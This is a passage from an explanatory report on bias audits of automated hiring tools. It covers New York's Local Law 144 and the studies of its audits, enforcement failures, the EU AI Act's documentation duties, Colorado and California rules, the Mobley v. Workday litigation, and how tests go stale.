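Suppose the chain reports an impact ratio of 0.72 for women. An auditor who has only the totals can check the arithmetic. With applicant records, the auditor might discover that the whole gap comes from applications for warehouse jobs. With access to the model, the auditor could find that women lose points for gaps in employment and measure how the results change when the tool ignores those gaps.

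Vendors often resist giving auditors the deepest access because competitors could copy a model whose internal parameters leaked. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) recommends that legislators consider a partial solution, in which the vendor keeps the model on its own computers and lets the auditor run any test remotely without seeing the parameters. The paper also reports that auditors whose work was published under New York's law did not typically state how much access they had, so readers of those audits can't tell which row of the table applies.

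### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The auditor must at least test for disparate impact by sex, race and ethnicity, using the selection or scoring rates and impact ratios described earlier. The law doesn't require auditors to examine age or disability. An employer that uses a covered tool has three main duties:

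1. It must have had an independent audit of the tool within the past year.
2. It must publish a summary on the employment section of its website, including the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants and the impact ratio for each group, and the number of people whose group is unknown.
3. It must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, and explain how to request an alternative process or an accommodation.

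The third duty does not require an employer to offer an alternative process, according to the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) refers to a right to "opt out", but the duty is weaker than that phrase may suggest.

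Local Law 144 sets no passing score. DCWP explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.3, keep using the tool and still comply. The employer may well be breaking discrimination law, but a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, handles those complaints.

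An auditor needs no licence or approval from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The vendor may arrange the audit, but the employer must make sure that one took place.

An audit can pool records from different types of job as well as from several employers, and DCWP has set no requirements for the test data that auditors may use when real records are too few. But auditors may not infer applicants' race from names or addresses. An employer with 50,000 real decisions and no data on race therefore can't use the surname method that lenders rely on, but it may be able to commission an audit that uses invented applicants.

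The law also defines the groups in an audit as those that employers must report on the EEO-1, the federal form that the EEOC is abolishing. Read literally, this definition could leave an auditor with no groups to compare. The city could argue that the law adopted the categories as they stood in 2021, but writing them into the rules would be safer.

### Null compliance

The first researchers to look for the audits found few. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster et al., 2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

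These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have sent their notices by email or put an audit on a page that the students missed. Employers may also have concluded that their tools aren't covered, since the law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under DCWP's rules, a tool meets this standard if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

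Suppose the retail chain and a competitor use the same CV-scoring tool in New York. The chain reads only the applications that score in the top quarter, so it relies solely on the score at that stage and needs an audit. The competitor's recruiters read every application and give the score the same weight as work history and availability, so it doesn't need one. A job seeker who finds no audit on the competitor's website can't tell whether it has broken the law, because that depends on how its recruiters use the score.

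Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". The term means that an employer is either obeying or breaking the law, but the public can't tell which. Researchers can count the employers that have published an audit, but they can't calculate a violation rate without knowing how many employers needed one.

Employers also have a financial reason to keep an unfavourable audit private. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. The law doesn't specify whether each tool, job posting or applicant counts separately. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiffs. An employer might therefore prefer to risk the penalty or change its process so that the law no longer applies.

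This makes the published results hard to interpret. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the impact ratios in Wright and colleagues' sample were above 0.8. The tools may have had little adverse impact, or the employers with the worst results may not have published them. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers couldn't tell whether the law was reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor.

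### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, from July 2023 to early November 2024. Their team included university researchers and staff of the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for stronger audit laws. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection, and they found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They counted each tool or job covered in a report as a separate audit. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had published an audit.

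| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Reports that used records of real decisions | 75% |
| Reports that used test data | 16% |
| Reports whose type of data was unclear | 9% |
| Audits with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| Audits with at least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| Audits that lacked race or sex for some applicants | 83% |
| Audits with no identifiable date of first use | 86% |
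| Audits with no identifiable job or position | 62% |

The 53% figure counts audits, while the earlier finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8 counts individual ratios, so both can be true. With the categories in the city's examples, an audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for combinations of the two. The group selected most often in each of these three sets has a ratio of 1 by definition, which leaves 20. If each of these had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 56% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Some low ratios will also be due to chance, because many of the groups are small. The 53% figure therefore doesn't show that half of the tools discriminate.

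All of the low ratios appeared in comparisons by race or by combinations of race and sex, and none came from comparing men with women overall. When Gerchick and colleagues treated each type of comparison as a separate result, 23% of the results included a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of those, a non-white group had a selection or scoring rate below four-fifths of a white group's. The other 59% followed no clear pattern.

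Ratios above 1 should be impossible, because the law compares each group with the one that does best. Most of those reported came from audits by DCI Consulting Group of tools made by HireVue, a vendor of hiring software. DCI described a method of combining data that sometimes made a group other than the best-performing one the comparison group. In another case, the auditor seems to have ignored groups that made up less than 2% of the data when choosing the comparison group but still reported their ratios.

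A correctly calculated ratio can mislead when being selected is bad for the applicant. HackerRank, which runs programming tests, published audits of software that detects plagiarism. Suppose such a tool flags 10% of one group and 5% of another. The city's formula gives the first group a ratio of 1.00 and the second a ratio of 0.50, so the group flagged less often appears to be disadvantaged. Gerchick and colleagues left these tools out of their analysis of ratios.

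Pooling was a more common problem. If the retail chain contributes 300 applicants to a pool of 200,000, it can rely on the pooled audit even though its own results barely affect the ratio. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the audit. Some figures for HireVue tools were identical in reports from different companies. Gerchick and colleagues think reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably contained results from the same analyses. That may be lawful, but a job seeker who reads JetBlue's audit wants to know how the company's own applicants fared.

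Some audits used test data so poor that the results show almost nothing about the tools. At least one auditor generated the tool's scores for fictional applicants with a random-number function, so every group had about the same chance of scoring above the median, regardless of how the tool treats real people. In another audit, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

Tools were also hard to follow over time. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some employers had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the team could archive it. The team recommends that employers file every audit with the enforcing agency, which would publish them all and keep the old versions.

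### Missing applicants and the range of possible ratios

An audit leaves out applicants whose race or sex is unknown, although it must state how many there are. In several audits, they outnumbered the applicants whose group was known. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these people could change the results. If a group has a known number of applicants and selections, and x other applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate must lie between two limits:

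Lowest rate = selected ÷ (known applicants + x)

Highest rate = (selected + x) ÷ (known applicants + x)

A group's selection rate is lowest if all the unknown applicants belong to it and the tool rejected them, and highest if they all belong to it and the tool selected them. Dividing each of these rates by the selection rate of the most selected group gives the range for the impact ratio.

Suppose a tool selected 45 of 100 applicants known to belong to a group, another 50 applicants have no recorded group, and the group with the highest selection rate has a rate of 50%. The reported impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50, or 0.90. If all 50 unrecorded applicants belong to the first group, its true selection rate could be as low as 45 ÷ 150, or 30%, if none of them were selected, and as high as 95 ÷ 150, or 63.3%, if all of them were. The true ratio could therefore be between 0.60 and 1.27. At the upper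 end, the first group would have the highest selection rate, and the other group's ratio would be 50 ÷ 63.3, or 0.79. A reported ratio of 0.90 is thus compatible with adverse impact against either group.

Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. If the group in the example makes up a fifth of the known applicants, it would account for 10 of the 50 unknown ones, and its selection rate would be between 45 ÷ 110 and 55 ÷ 110. The impact ratio would then be between 0.82 and 1.00, so the tool would pass the four-fifths rule.

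| Assumption about the unknown applicants | Range in the example | Ratios in the study that could be below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All belong to the group in question | 0.60 to 1.27 | 70% |
| Same mix of groups as the known applicants | 0.82 to 1.00 | 28% |

Neither percentage estimates how many tools have an adverse impact, because both calculations assume the most extreme outcomes for the unknown applicants. The second assumption may also be too reassuring. Gerchick and colleagues reviewed research on demographic data and thought it unlikely that people who withhold their race have the same mix of backgrounds as those who state it.

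Employers could narrow the range with almost no effort because they know which of the unknown applicants advanced. Suppose the tool selected 25 of the 50. In the worst case for the group, it includes all 25 rejected applicants and none of the selected ones, so its rate is 45 ÷ 125. In the best case, it includes only the 25 selected ones, and its rate is 70 ÷ 125. If the top group's rate stays at 50%, the ratio lies between 0.72 and 1.12. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits include both the outcomes of unknown applicants and a range for each ratio, neither of which New York requires.

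### Who pays the auditor and what a "pass" means

The employer or vendor usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports unfavorable results may lose next year's contract. Nearly all the tools with reports for 2023 and 2024 had the same auditor in both years, though that could simply reflect convenience. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they work under professional standards and independence rules that developed over decades. Lam and colleagues note that comparable protections for AI audits are only starting to emerge.

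Companies can also influence the result by choosing which period or region the data cover, though the auditor should explain any restriction. If a tool's impact ratios over four quarters were 0.74, 0.86, 0.78 and 0.81, an audit of the second quarter alone would look reassuring. Researchers call this "discrimination-hacking", after searching data for a statistically significant result. A company could also approach several auditors and hire the most accommodating one. Gerchick and colleagues discuss both as risks, but people outside the companies can't easily check how often either happens.

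Some companies have claimed more than their audits support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but Gerchick and colleagues could not find the number of applicants in each group in the public version of the audit. An audit based entirely on test data came with a dashboard that showed every result as green on a scale of green, yellow and red.

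Another auditor, BABL AI, declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues cite its audits of a matching tool made by Eightfold as examples, and they found no published audit that the firm described as failed. Lam and colleagues developed the criterion audit at BABL AI. In this kind of audit, a pass means that the company met the stated criteria. If the criteria concern how the company tested its tool, a company can pass with poor impact ratios or incomplete data. This use of "pass" is defensible among auditors, but a job seeker will probably take it to mean that the tool is unbiased. The lack of published failures is weak evidence against the firm, because a company that fails can stop using the tool or fix the problem before an audit is published.

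Auditors told Groves and colleagues, in interviews summarised by Gerchick and colleagues, that they had serious difficulty getting the data they needed. They also worried that vague rules would let bad actors cherry-pick data or comply in name only. Lam and colleagues add that without agreed procedures, auditors have to invent their own and may be liable if their assurance turns out to be false. These problems explain many of the weak audits, but they don't excuse random scores or sweeping claims, since an auditor can always decline to give an opinion when the evidence is inadequate.

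### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP relied mainly on complaints, so the auditors called the city's 311 helpline to report problems with hiring tools. Staff misdirected 75% of these calls, so they never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

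DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and the publication of results. DCWP had not used its own formal enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Both reviews probably missed the most serious offenders, employers that unlawfully published nothing, because the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits.

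In June 2025, DCWP's commissioner told the City Council that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said it had received few complaints. That is poor evidence of compliance, because DCWP asks people who complain for the name and type of the tool, and an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know either.

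DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to record and route complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. The refusal to look for violations proactively matters most. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave DCWP no power to do this, but the Comptroller concluded that DCWP had the power and rarely used it.

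The agency has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division under Sam Levine, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over early in 2026. The law firm expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. In a speech reported by The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws against AI companies. His early priorities also include pricing and subscriptions, so the new staff will have to divide their time between these and Local Law 144. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees.

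*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes a Connecticut law, effective in October 2027, that draws on New York City's but does not require an audit. Employers must tell applicants which tool they use, what it is for and which personal data it analyses. If someone alleges discrimination, a court may consider whether the employer tested the tool for bias. This gives employers a reason to test thoroughly, because a judge is more likely to examine the method closely than a job seeker reading a website. But the public may not see the results unless someone sues.

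## Documentation and responsibility between developer and deployer

Auditors, regulators and judges usually look at a decision long after a company has made it. Suppose the retail chain's tool rejects an applicant in March 2028 and she complains the following January. By then the vendor may have retrained the model four times, and the chain may have changed its cutoff. The records the two companies kept determine whether anyone can establish why the tool rejected her.

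### What the records have to make possible

| What a reader must be able to do | Record needed | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the version | Version numbers for the software and its settings, logged with each decision | The chain tests today's model and learns little about the one used in March |
| See the intended use | The jobs, applicants and decisions the developer designed the tool for | Nobody can tell whether the tool failed or the chain misused it |
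| Repeat the test | The test data, metric, cutoff and code | Nobody can check a reported impact ratio of 0.86 |
| Trace the decision to a person | Names of the people who approved the tool, set the cutoff and handled the application | Each company can blame the other |

Sharma and Molamohammadi warn that vendors may not keep old versions of their models and that employers may not log their settings. They recommend logging which version, configuration and threshold applied to every screening decision, and whether anyone overrode the result. These logs need little storage, about half a gigabyte for a million applications at 500 bytes per decision. Keeping old models takes more space, but a logged version number is of little use if the vendor has deleted that version.

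### The EU's four documents

The AI Act divides this information among four documents.

| Document | Who produces it | Who uses it | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex IV) | Developer | Authorities, on request | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| Logs | The system, automatically | Developer and deployer | Six months |
| Instructions for use | Developer | Deployer | Ten years, as part of the technical documentation |
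| Fundamental-rights impact assessment | Some deployers | Deployer and authorities | No fixed period |

Annex IV requires the developer to state the system's intended purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones. The file must also cover the main design choices, the origin of the training data, the expected accuracy for particular groups, the risk management system, later changes and the plan for monitoring the system after sale. The people responsible must sign and date the test reports. A complete file would meet most of the needs in the first table, but only for the product as the vendor sells it. It would not contain the retail chain's cutoff or the results for its applicants.

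The chain has no general right to see that file. It receives the instructions for use, which must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances that could create risks, and the measures for human oversight. They must also explain how to collect and interpret the logs. The chain has to follow these instructions, monitor the tool and keep the logs it controls.

If the chain deletes its logs after six months, the earliest the Act allows, they will be gone when an applicant complains ten months after her rejection. The chain should base its retention period on how long people have to bring a claim, within the limits of privacy law.

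A fundamental-rights impact assessment describes how the deployer will use a system and how often, whom the system will affect, what harm it might cause, and what the deployer will do if that harm occurs. Sharma and Molamohammadi list impact assessments among deployers' duties in general, but Article 27 requires them only from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city council that screens applicants with the chain's tool would need an assessment, but the chain would not.

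### Who carries out the conformity assessment

The developer must complete the technical documentation before the conformity assessment, because the assessment relies on it. For a hiring tool, the developer checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, checks the documentation against Articles 8 to 15, and confirms that it developed the tool as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

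| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and other stand-alone systems without biometrics | The developer |
| Biometric system whose developer has fully applied harmonised standards | The developer or an outside body, as the developer chooses |
| Biometric system for which standards are missing or only partly applied | An outside body |
| System built into a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, often an outside body |

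The developer knows the system best, and self-assessment avoids long waits for the few qualified outside bodies. However, the people who decided to compare the training data with the occupation's workforce may also judge whether that was the right comparison. An authority can later demand the documentation and disagree with their judgment, but by then the tool may have screened thousands of people.

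### Colorado's notices, explanations and records

Colorado has moved away from the EU's approach by dropping the risk management and impact assessments that the state's original AI Act required. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) instead specifies what companies must tell each other and the people they assess. It applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision about employment, credit, insurance or several other areas.

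The vendor must tell the retail chain what the tool is for, which uses are harmful, what categories of data it was trained on, what its known limitations are, and how to monitor it and carry out human review. The vendor must also notify the chain of material updates and keep version identifiers and changelogs for three years. The chain's main duties depend on the stage of the decision.

| When | What the retail chain must do |
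|---|---|
| Before using the tool | Give a clear notice that it uses the tool, with instructions for learning more |
| Within 30 days of rejecting someone | Describe the tool's role in plain language, explain the applicant's rights, and say how to request the tool's name, version, developer and data sources |
| If a rejected applicant asks | Explain how to correct wrong personal data and offer human review, as far as commercially reasonable |
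| For three years after the decision | Keep records that show compliance |

The reviewer needs training, access to the primary evidence and the authority to overturn the decision, and must not simply default to the tool's output. The chain could check this with the planted-error test described earlier.

Colorado's SB 26-189 does not require the developer or the deployer to compare outcomes across groups. Developers have to disclose "known" limitations, so a developer that has never tested its tool for adverse impact has less to disclose than one that has. Applicants can still sue under Colorado's anti-discrimination law, and complying with SB 26-189 is not a defence.

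In such a case, the court divides fault between developer and deployer. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or agreed to. If the vendor's instructions forbid using the score as the sole reason for rejection but the chain rejects everyone below 75, the vendor might escape liability, unless its salespeople had recommended that use. The law voids indemnities that would shift either company's liability for its own discriminatory conduct to the other.

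Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and record-keeping duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix a curable violation. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### The court challenge and the draft rules

xAI sued over the original Colorado act in April 2026, alleging that the act violated several parts of the US Constitution (HR Dive, 2026). A magistrate judge then paused enforcement at the joint request of xAI, the US Justice Department and Colorado. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the pause protects companies from investigation and penalties for violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order, as quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, also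 covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session, which includes SB 26-189.

*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was still suspended in October. The new law could therefore take effect on 1 January 2027 with the state unable to penalise anyone who ignores it. Applicants can still bring discrimination claims under other laws.

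The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations and human review by the same date. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* listed a hearing on the draft for 26 October. An interim draft of 6 October kept the January start, and the department said it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Responding for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this enforcement promise doesn't bind the department, and asked for at least 12 months between final rules and compliance. EPIC, a privacy group, joined other consumer advocates in asking for stronger rules.

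Much depends on when a tool "materially influences" a decision. The August draft offered two possible standards, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). Under both, certain factors create a presumption of influence, which a company can rebut with evidence that a person made an independent judgement. They differ mainly in how hard the presumption is to rebut. The Chamber wants a narrower presumption than the one in the October draft.

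### California's use of testing as evidence

California's civil-rights regulations make bias testing relevant to both a discrimination claim and the defence, though they do not require it. A court can consider the quality, effectiveness, recency and scope of the testing, its results, and the company's response. It can also consider the absence of testing.

A test therefore does not automatically protect the employer. If the retail chain relies on a two-year-old national audit that pools all its jobs, the plaintiff can attack the audit's age and scope. If the chain tested each job last quarter, found a ratio of 0.74 in one and replaced the model, the unfavourable result may help its defence because the chain acted on it. The four-year record-keeping duty also covers data from the automated system.

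*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares Colorado's law with California's separate privacy regulations on automated decisions. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, but California's apply only to businesses above certain size or data-use thresholds.

| | Colorado SB 26-189 | California privacy rules | California civil-rights rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| When they cover a hiring tool | It materially influences the decision | It replaces human decision-making | It makes the decision or helps a person make it |
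| Role of testing | None required | Can support an exemption from the opt-out and appeal duty | Evidence for either side |

The retail chain and the competitor from the New York example have different duties here too. The chain relies solely on the score to reject applicants, so both Colorado's law and California's privacy rules probably cover its use. The competitor's recruiters read every application. If they also understand the score and have authority to disregard it, California's privacy rules don't cover the competitor's use, but Colorado's law probably still does. The civil-rights rules cover both companies.

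California's privacy rules normally require a company to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person. An employer is exempt if it uses an AI tool solely to assess ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. To rely on this exemption safely, the employer needs evidence that the tool works and does not unlawfully discriminate.

### How three sound parts can make a discriminatory system

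Suppose the retail chain's tool has three parts. A parser from one vendor turns CVs into structured records, another vendor's model scores the records, and the chain rejects everyone who scores below 75. Each company tests its own part on data from 1,000 men and 1,000 women.

| Part | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Share of CVs with an error | 12% for each sex |
| Ranking model | Scores for hand-checked records | 250 men and 250 women score at least 75 |
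| Cutoff | Whether every applicant faces the same one | Yes |

The parser makes errors equally often in men's and women's CVs, but the errors affect their scores differently. In men's CVs it usually misreads an old job, which doesn't change the score. In women's CVs it often loses the job they took after a career break, and the model deducts 15 points when the latest job is missing. Of the 120 women whose CVs contain an error, 60 should have scored between 76 and 89 but instead score between 61 and 74, and the chain rejects them. The other 60 would have scored below 50 even without the error.

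The complete system selects 250 men and 190 women, an impact ratio of 0.76, and the difference is statistically significant (z = 3.2). With a cutoff of 50, the 60 misread women would have advanced, eliminating the disparity. The parser's errors, the model's deduction and the chain's cutoff together cause the disparity.

Small disparities can also accumulate. If each of three successive stages has an impact ratio of 0.9, every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73.

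### Liability without access

The rejected women can sue the retail chain under Title VII, but the chain may be unable to find out what went wrong. The parser vendor doesn't know how the model treats a missing job. The model vendor sees the records but may not see the original CVs, and the chain sees only scores. Sharma and Molamohammadi add that job platforms may hold applicant data that an employer needs for an audit, without any duty to share it. Even if the chain finds the fault, it can't repair another company's parser.

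They go too far when they also argue that no single company could see enough to audit the whole system, even if all of them cooperated. The chain can detect the disparity from its own applicants' outcomes without inspecting either vendor's software. To find the cause, it could correct a sample of parsed records by hand and ask the model's vendor to score them again. If the 60 women then reach 75, the parser's errors explain the gap. This test requires the vendor's cooperation but not access to its source code.

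Companies can secure that cooperation in their contracts. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend specifying who fixes bias in the data and who fixes bias in the settings, by when, and at whose expense. They also want employers to set a threshold for suspending the tool, prepare a manual process to replace it, and reconsider past applicants whom a newly discovered fault may have affected.

Some laws also cover companies that supply components of AI systems. Article 25 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs. Free and open-source components are mostly exempt. A company that combines components, such as a parser and a model, into a hiring system may become the "provider" of that system. In Colorado, a company that markets a component for consequential decisions counts as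 a developer, unless someone builds the component into such a tool without the company's knowledge.

### *Mobley v. Workday* and the vendor's liability

The lawsuit against Workday is the leading American test of whether applicants can hold a vendor responsible. After dismissing the first complaint, Judge Lin allowed an amended one to proceed in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she rejected the theory that Workday was an "employment agency", because nothing supported the claim that it recruited candidates. But she found that Workday could plausibly be an "agent", since employers might have delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing applicants.

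On this reasoning, a vendor's liability depends on what its product does. A company whose software automatically rejects applicants may have taken over hiring decisions, even if the employer chose the settings, while a company that sells the employer a spreadsheet probably has not. At that stage, the judge only had to decide whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim.

| Ruling in 2026 | What it leaves open |
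|---|---|
| March: the federal age-discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees | Whether Workday's tools disadvantaged older applicants |
| 29 May: attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data | What those tests found |
| 22 June: claims under California law may proceed | Whether Workday designs and runs the tools from California, as the plaintiffs allege |
| July: Workday may not appeal the age-discrimination ruling immediately | Whether an appeal court will eventually agree with that ruling |

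HR Dive reports that the March decision also dismissed some California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim, with permission to amend the complaint. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) covers the June ruling, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* covers the July one. None of these rulings found that Workday's software discriminated or that Workday acted as an agent when an employer rejected an applicant.

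On 10 November, Workday asked the judge not to certify classes of applicants alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability, and to break up the age group that more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says that employers made all the decisions, that two companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer switches these features on and configures them. It also says there is no evidence that the tools scored most of the people in the age group.

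Logs linking each application to the features that processed it could largely settle that last point. The other data are incomplete too. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data obtained from the company did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.

Workday also argues that applicants described the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence in its favour, because most applicants for most jobs are unsuccessful whatever software the employer uses. A useful comparison would show whether employers rejected older applicants disproportionately more often where the features were on. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

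### When a test becomes stale

A test result describes one version of a tool, with one cutoff, for one group of applicants. If any of these changes, the result may no longer hold, even if the law requires only an annual audit.

The law focuses most on software changes. Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines when a system is "substantially modified", although Sharma and Molamohammadi write that the EU doesn't. A substantial modification is a change that was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose, and it requires a new assessment. A vendor can therefore avoid a new assessment each quarter by planning and documenting quarterly retraining in advance. Colorado's "material update" is broader in one respect, because it includes new default settings likely to affect the tool's outputs, but it excludes bug fixes that don't affect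 them.

Neither definition covers a deployer that raises its own cutoff, although doing so can push an impact ratio below 0.8, as the earlier example of scoring tools showed. The chain can check for this without the vendor's help by applying the new cutoff to stored scores and recalculating the ratios before making the change.

A change in the applicant pool is harder to notice because the tool stays the same. Suppose the tool selects 60% of applicants with retail experience and 20% of those without, regardless of sex. In spring, 50% of male and 45% of female applicants have experience, so the tool selects 40% of the men and 38% of the women, a ratio of 0.95. By autumn, a competitor that employed mostly men has closed, and 80% of male and 50% of female applicants have experience. The tool now selects 52% of the men and 40% of the women, and the ratio is 0.77. The chain then needs to know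 whether retail experience is a justified criterion, which may not have seemed urgent in spring.

Sharma and Molamohammadi say employers can't tell whether a disparity comes from an update or from a change in the applicants. Employers often could if they kept a fixed reference set. The chain could keep 500 CVs and score them again after every update. If their scores change, the software has changed. If the scores stay the same while the impact ratio for real applicants falls, the applicants are the more likely cause. The method fails if an update affects a type of CV that the set lacks, so the chain should add new examples over time.

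| Signal | What the chain should do |
|---|---|
| Any component has a new version number | Score the reference set before using the new version on applicants |
| The cutoff changes | Recalculate ratios from stored scores |
| Applicants' experience, location or source shifts | Recalculate ratios for recent applicants, job by job |
| Average scores move although no version has changed | Score the reference set, then ask vendors about unannounced updates |
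| Parsing errors, overrides or complaints increase | Examine individual cases and test the affected groups |

Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend an audit at least every quarter, as well as after updates and major changes in the applicants. More frequent monitoring produces more false alarms. If the chain tests for significance every month at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even when nothing is wrong. A single alarm should therefore lead to a closer test rather than an automatic shutdown, unless the disparity is large.

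### Why written results can discourage testing

Written test results can help an employer show that it looked for discrimination and corrected it, but they can also be evidence that it knew about a problem and did nothing. Suppose the chain thinks there is a 30% chance that a tool it plans to introduce has an unlawful disparity. If it does, the chain expects a 10% chance of a lawsuit costing $2 million, or $5 million if the plaintiffs find a test result that the chain ignored. A test costs $20,000, and a correction that removes the legal risk costs $50,000.

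| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do not test | 0.3 × 0.1 × $2,000,000 = $60,000 |
| Test, and correct any disparity | $20,000 + 0.3 × $50,000 = $35,000 |
| Test, and ignore any disparity | $20,000 + 0.3 × 0.1 × $5,000,000 = $170,000 |

Testing and acting on the result costs the chain the least, while testing and ignoring the result costs the most. But if the chance of a lawsuit falls from 10% to 2%, the expected cost of not testing is only $12,000, so weaker enforcement can make it cheaper not to test. Testing before launch also has an advantage over testing a tool already in use, because the tool hasn't yet rejected anyone when an unfavourable result comes in.

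Some companies ask their lawyers to direct the testing. Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications made for legal advice from the other side in a lawsuit. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports that in *Mobley*, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data because its lawyers had curated them. The ruling does not make every test privileged just because a lawyer receives a copy.

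A good argument for privilege is that a company may search more thoroughly for faults if its opponents can't use each one in court. Privilege also doesn't cover the underlying facts, so plaintiffs who obtain the application records can calculate selection rates themselves. But that is little help when the records don't include age or race, or when only the vendor can run the model.

A company usually can't use privileged results as a defence and keep the rest of the same testing secret. This limits the value of privilege in California, where an employer needs to show a court what it tested and how it responded. To address this, a company can have lawyers direct the early experiments and then run a separate, documented test of the final model itself. The court can check that test, but it may never learn how many earlier versions failed.

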